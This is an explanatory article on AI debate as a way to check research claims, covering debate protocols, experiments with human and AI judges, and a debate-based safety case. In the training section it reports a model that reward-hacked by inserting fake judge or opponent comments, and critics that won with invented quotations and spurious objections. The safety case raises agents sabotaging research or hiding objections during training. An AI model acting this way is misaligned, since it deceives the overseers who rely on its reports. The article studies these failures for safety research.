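Bob could tell the judge that the argument contains an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge would have no obvious way to tell the two cases apart. A judge who always believed the objection would reject many sound arguments.

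Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that factors are hard to find. They worry more about arguments that look normal, which they could construct for every physics question they studied. A debater supports a wrong answer with a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then supports that subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend. The debater doesn't have to know which assumptions are false.

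*Writeup* gives an example about water squirting from two pipes. One researcher, playing both sides, was confident that without friction the water must travel equally far from each pipe, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one pipe would squirt farther. The researcher was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not identify the mistake.

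Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can settle only questions in MA, a class close to NP. Roughly, these are questions with an argument short enough for the debaters to write out in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accept this restriction in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They formalised one of their theorems in Lean. Their protocol lets an honest debater win with limited computing power, but it requires the complete argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a drawback because an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version that people can judge is too long to produce.

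### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. After Bob has estimated the chance that the original claim is true, each round works as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
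2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. Alice gains points if the new estimates show that the old one was wrong in the direction Alice said, and loses points if they show the opposite.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the final round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. Alice also receives a small reward at the start for an answer that agrees with Bob's first estimate.

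Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 subclaims, of which one is false, and neither system can tell which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, because Bob is saying that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim and say that 99% is too low, but the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains very little. In the original protocol, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false, and he would have lost 99 times out of 100.

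This creates a new problem for honest provers, because Bob can also cast slight doubt on every step of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of changing is at most ρε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion.

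Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose two-thirds of the studies do. Reversing the majority would require a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to be wrong, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false.

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of d rounds, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits Alice's average reward to about

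(share of questions Alice answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1).

Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly as often as possible. The second part holds even if the argument is unstable, so the protocol does not reward a prover for obfuscation, although it may reject a sound argument.

These guarantees are averages over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers. A developer wouldn't have those answers, so training would have to find an equivalent strategy without them. The bound on the computing power Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

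The theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because of how the paper defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and coauthored the corrected version of July 2026 with others.

### Choosing subclaims at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits the claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on it. At the end, a person judges one question.

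Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least about a 26% chance of finding an error. But if Alice relies on only 50 supporting papers, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

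With d levels of subclaims, one debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64. Running the debate 293 times raises it to at least 99%. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything would require 99³, or 970,299, human judgements.

The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question separately instead of on average, and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses the judge only by asking questions can need substantially fewer human judgements. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to each problem.

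The guarantee assumes that the final judgements are correct. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true answers, and these mistakes were independent, an honest Alice would lose about three of 293 debates on average and have a 95% chance of losing at least one. A single loss would therefore not show that the claim was false, and someone would have to decide how many losses to allow before rejecting it.

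Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols without a second debater, in which one system proves to the judge that it has carried out a computation correctly. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result stays correct when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong, or if the judgements have a special algebraic structure. They also need a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Alice can split up a claim as the debate proceeds.

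### When the judge runs out of time

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a different limit, the amount of evidence a judge can take in. In their model, both debaters know every fact about the world, and each reveals N facts to a judge who updates perfectly on them. If the answer depends on at most N facts, the correct answer wins, because either debater can reveal them all. If it depends on even one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible.

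One reason an honest debater can lose is that some claims take longer to prove than to doubt. Suppose a claim is true only if ten facts all hold, and the judge initially gives each an independent 50% chance. If each side can present only five facts, the honest debater can establish five of the ten, while the other debater can talk about something irrelevant. Five facts remain unknown, so the judge gives the true claim a 1 in 32 chance.

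A dishonest debater can also waste time by raising an unlikely problem that the opponent has to explain away. In other cases, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so the result depends on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by changing the order of speaking. If that changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

Debate works better in this model when each fact is independent evidence, because the strengths of the arguments then add up and their order no longer matters. A short debate can still mislead the judge. If one side has 20 arguments of strength 1 and the other has three of strength 5, the first side has the better case, with a total strength of 20 against 15. But if each side may present only three arguments, the judge hears 3 against 15.

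### Proofs, physics and philosophy

The theorems apply to research only if its arguments have the structure they assume.

| Assumption | Written proof | Calculation in theoretical physics | Philosophical argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument splits into short steps | Yes, though there may be too many to write out | The algebra does, but the case for an approximation may not | The inferences do, but judgements of plausibility may not |
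| The judge can settle the final step | Usually | For algebra, yes; for an approximation, only with experience | Often not, if the step is a premise |
| The conclusion survives a few errors | Rarely | Sometimes, if several calculations support it | Sometimes, if several arguments support it |
| Everyone accepts how the steps combine | Yes | Mostly | Often not |

Mathematics meets the first two assumptions best, and a formal proof is the extreme case of an argument made of checkable steps. But a proof usually needs every step, so the guarantees that depend on stability offer little help. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. If Bob has no idea where the error is, a random choice finds it on average once in 1,000 debates, so it would be quicker to read the whole proof. Splitting the proof in half repeatedly doesn't help, because ρ = 2 at each level and it takes ten levels to reach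 a single step, which multiplies to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Debate can still save a lot of work if Bob can find the error, because he can then lead the judge to it in ten rounds. No theorem guarantees that a debater with limited computing power will find it. If Bob finds nothing, the judge is in the same position as someone with a clean report from an AI referee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

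In physics, debate suits a deterministic simulation. The debaters can repeatedly halve the period in dispute until they disagree about a single time step, as long as they can describe the system's state briefly. Irving and colleagues point out that this method fails for simulations with random events. A dishonest debater could report 100 coin tosses that all came up heads. The chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰, but no single step exposes the deception because each toss is plausible.

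An approximation is harder to debate than a line of algebra. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge reached by explicit steps from knowledge learned by seeing many examples, and debate is designed for the first kind. A physicist may trust an approximation because it has worked in similar problems, but may be unable to turn that experience into steps a judge can follow. Several separate calculations can make the argument more stable. For example, nine calculations might agree on a conclusion that holds as long as most of them are correct. If the conclusion is false, at least five of them are wrong, so one picked at random will be faulty more than half the time. But if all nine use the same bad approximation, the judge still has to recognise that it is bad.

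In philosophy, debaters can narrow a dispute about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and cross-examination can expose a term that changes meaning during the argument. But a dispute about a premise may not break down into simpler questions. Two systems arguing about teleportation could agree that everything depends on whether a person can survive as one of two identical copies. The judge would then have to settle a question on which philosophers disagree, and the theorems assume that the judge's answer is correct. Training would teach the systems to satisfy that judge, and a judge with the opposite view could reward the opposite answer.

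Li and colleagues assume that everyone accepts the rule for combining subclaims before the debate starts. Philosophers have no such rule for deciding, for example, how many counterexamples outweigh a theory's simplicity. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to several independent arguments for a philosophical position, although these may resemble the drug studies, where a few errors do not matter. If the debaters also argue about the rule, they need another agreed way to settle that dispute, which the theorem does not provide.

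## Debate between AI systems: what the experiments show

The theorems about debate assume a judge who answers the last question correctly. To measure how accurate real judges are, researchers use questions whose answers are known but hidden from the judge. They compare how often the judge is right after a debate with how often the judge is right in two other conditions. In one, the judge answers alone, which shows how much the judge already knew. In the other, called consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer with no opponent.

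How good debate looks depends on the form of consultancy it is compared with. In strict consultancy, the researchers make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time. Suppose a model is right 74% of the time and the judge believes everything it writes. The judge will be right 74% of the time if the model picks its own answer, but only 50% if the researchers assign it. Debate can therefore look good just because strict consultancy is a weak baseline. Open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer, is a fairer comparison.

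Good results on such tests may not carry over to questions without a known answer. An answer key usually exists because experts agree on what counts as a mistake, so a judge can often confirm a mistake once someone points it out. On an open question, the judge may be consistently wrong about the decisive point, and nobody could measure how often. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

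### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues (2018) tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people instead, mostly students from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, and the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about it and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a strict consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 46% of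 the judges' mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In another experiment, with GPT-4 as the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

Language models soon became better debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) repeated the hidden-story design with AI debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Later that year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested AI judges on mathematics, programming and logic as well. Debate still beat strict consultancy, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

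The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A debater can win by quoting the right sentence when the judge hasn't read the story, but when the judge can already see everything, the debater has to help the judge reason better, which is harder. A referee can already see all of a proof or philosophical argument, so the less encouraging 2024 results are more relevant to checking research.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

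*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The baseline was open consultancy.

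They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. A judge who accepted every answer from a model that is right 74% of the time would score 0.85 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, or about 0.42 overall. The table gives the change in macro-F1 in points, where one point is 0.01. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

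| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, within the noise | 82% | 31% |
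| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, within the noise | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written.

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected s as too small only if s was below n, but the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three nodes, for example, the total is at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, yet the program would accept 3. The judge had first approved the program, but after seeing this objection it worked through a small case of its own and rejected the program.

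In a failed debate, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the program treated n = 0 as a special case, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

A single critique produced almost all the benefit. Adding rebuttals barely changed the verdicts in the three successful pairings. With Claude on the grid puzzles, a full debate cost about $1.55 per problem, while a critique and verdict cost $0.76.

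The size of the gains is less certain than the difference between the pairings. Simpler instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic, which cut the first gain in the table from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters cut it to 3.3. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues only hypothesize that debate could help in fields where answers are harder to verify.

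The pilot debates on competition mathematics are a warning for anyone checking proofs. In one, the critic approved a wrong final answer after checking little more than the arithmetic. In another, the final answer was right, but the critic accepted the most important step without a proof. A grader who marked only final answers would have counted the second debate as a success.

### Human judges and AI judges

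*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. The 507 participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements for three rounds.

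Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After debate, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Strict consultancy made no significant difference, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges' confidence was a useful but limited guide to whether they were right. Across the debates with a single judge or a group, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

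Combining people's separate votes helped more. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges were less consistent. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models already knew many of the facts, so debate could add little. They also tested panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, some with a planted false belief. Forcing such a panel to reach consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because members tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right.

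The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists verify them, and each question depended on a fact rather than a long chain of reasoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people revise beliefs than about how they would judge a proof.

### Training models by debate

In all these experiments the debaters were people or models whose training was already finished. Training a model to debate is a harder test, because the model can learn over thousands of attempts what fools the judge. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to earn high scores without doing better work.

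Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. Training worked as follows:

1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob, played by the same model, writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct.
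4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The comparison runs did not include Bob. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, except in one run, where they trained directly on those answers to show what was achievable.

They tracked the model's accuracy and the judge's. For the judge they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

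MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. If the model then learns to be more convincing but gets no better at mathematics, the judge might accept 68 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. The model's reward, which is the share of solutions accepted, rises from 75% to 93%, while the MCC falls to 0.25.

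Similarly, when the model was trained without Bob, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Alice had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's reports shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge's MCC stayed high for much longer than without Bob. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between debate-free training and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

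The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reports to fewer than fifty words. This sped up reward hacking, but letting Alice reply to Bob made up for much of the damage. Bob still invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote in capitals, and the weakened judge often accepted his claims.

Even with the normal judge, the result depended on the word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, but a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They describe similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

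The experiment has other limits. There were only three runs without Bob and four with him, and the judge and the debaters were similar models. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could win. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. He learned to tell right answers from wrong ones much more easily than he learned to convince the judge which were which.

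### Whether the judge found the real mistake

A judge can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, and a debater who wins with a bad objection might win just as easily against a sound proof. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets for checking the judge's reason as well as the verdict. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and one also includes questions on law. Each question has long solutions that experts have examined, and most of the flawed solutions have a note on where or why they fail.

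A model taking the test has to decide whether a solution is flawed and, if so, identify the error. For the mathematics and science questions, it must find the first faulty step. Some of the programming data contains arguments that correctly identify a program as faulty but misdescribe the bug, and the model has to explain what is wrong with the argument.

These notes could explain why debate stops working as questions become harder. Judges may find the debates harder to follow, or debaters may increasingly win by making false objections. Recchia and colleagues point out that accuracy falls in both cases, but debate rewards dishonesty only in the second. The datasets are still small, with 190 mathematics solutions and 382 science solutions that experts marked as reliable. An AI model, which can make mistakes, also decides whether an answer matches the experts' description of the error.

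None of these experiments tested debate on a philosophical argument, a new derivation in theoretical physics or an unpublished theorem. Of the nearest cases, Barnes and Christiano's physics debates used textbook-style puzzles, which are much easier to mark. The truth-seeking researchers could compare their debate-based scores only with human ratings, so their results are much less conclusive. Debate is a reasonable idea for checking research in these fields, but there is no direct evidence that it works.

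### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe to use. The argument addresses the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and about 12 hours later it returns something like a research paper, replacing one or two weeks of human work. The company then resets the data centre. Another version of the model debates whether the paper contains false claims, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all of a fixed number of debates.

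The argument rests on four claims: (1) training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, (2) playing it well means giving correct answers most of the time, (3) the error rate stays low during use because training continues, and (4) the remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% are bad, the fourth claim holds only if effective sabotage takes many more than ten bad actions. The claim would also fail if agents in different runs could coordinate.

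| What the argument assumes | What the experiments show |
|---|---|
| The agent does not hold back good strategies during training | Models that Kenton and colleagues told to give wrong answers soon went back to solving the problems. Nobody has tested a model that hides its aims |
| A debater cannot win with an error that neither side can find | No direct evidence. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which none of the 2026 experiments used |
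| Judges reward correct answers reliably | Mixed. An AI judge stayed fairly accurate during training in mathematics, but people reached only 57.6% in Carro and colleagues' experiment |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low during use | No direct evidence |
| A few errors cannot cause serious harm | This depends on the data centre and the work, which debate experiments don't test |

The largest gap is in the first assumption. A model might avoid raising its strongest objections during training to hide them from people. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and they conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. They limit it to research questions without value judgements, so it would not cover an agent working on ethics.

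### Running a debate on a research claim

The experiments favour a short debate about a specific claim, with a judge who does some checking.

1. **Choose one claim.** Use a lemma, an approximation or a premise instead of a whole paper. Write down what would show that the claim is false.
2. **Test the judge and the critic.** Collect similar arguments with known verdicts, including some with planted errors. Suppose the judge alone classifies 26 of 40 correctly and the critic classifies 34. The judge should get close to 34 after reading the critiques. If the judge stays at 26, the critiques aren't helping. If the critic also scores only 26, find a better critic.
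3. **Record the judge's opinion.** Before the debate, the judge writes down a probability that the claim is true.
4. **Ask for one critique.** The critic may agree with the claim. If it disagrees, it has to give a check that the judge can carry out, such as a counterexample or a faulty line. Set a word limit.
5. **Do the check.** The judge works through it and tries at least one case that neither debater has mentioned.
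6. **Add a reply if necessary.** A reply is most useful when the judge can't settle the point alone.
7. **Repeat with other judges.** Change the order of the arguments, and have the judges vote separately before they talk to one another.
8. **Record the reason.** Write down the verdict together with the check that decided it. If no check did, record the claim as incompletely verified.

Several warning signs come from debates in which the judge went wrong or a debater tried to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

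| Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| A debater quotes a line that isn't in the work | Search the original for every quotation |
| The critic repeats a calculation after the other side has pointed out a missing step | Redo the calculation, or run the program |
| The objections concern the wording of the question | Ask whether the conclusion changes under the other reading |
| A debater writes that the judge is already convinced | Delete the remark and judge the argument again |
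| The winner relies on length, bold type or capitals | Put both arguments into plain text of similar length |
| The judge's reasons repeat a debater's sentences | Ask the judge for a new example or an independent derivation |
| Both debaters agree, but neither has examined the hardest step | Treat that step as unchecked |
| The verdict changes with the order of the arguments | Don't rely on the verdict |

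If the debate ends in a dispute over a physical approximation, the judge can ask for a case with a known solution and check the approximation against it. If the dispute is over a philosophical premise, the judge can report the premise and the strongest objection to it instead of voting on the premise.
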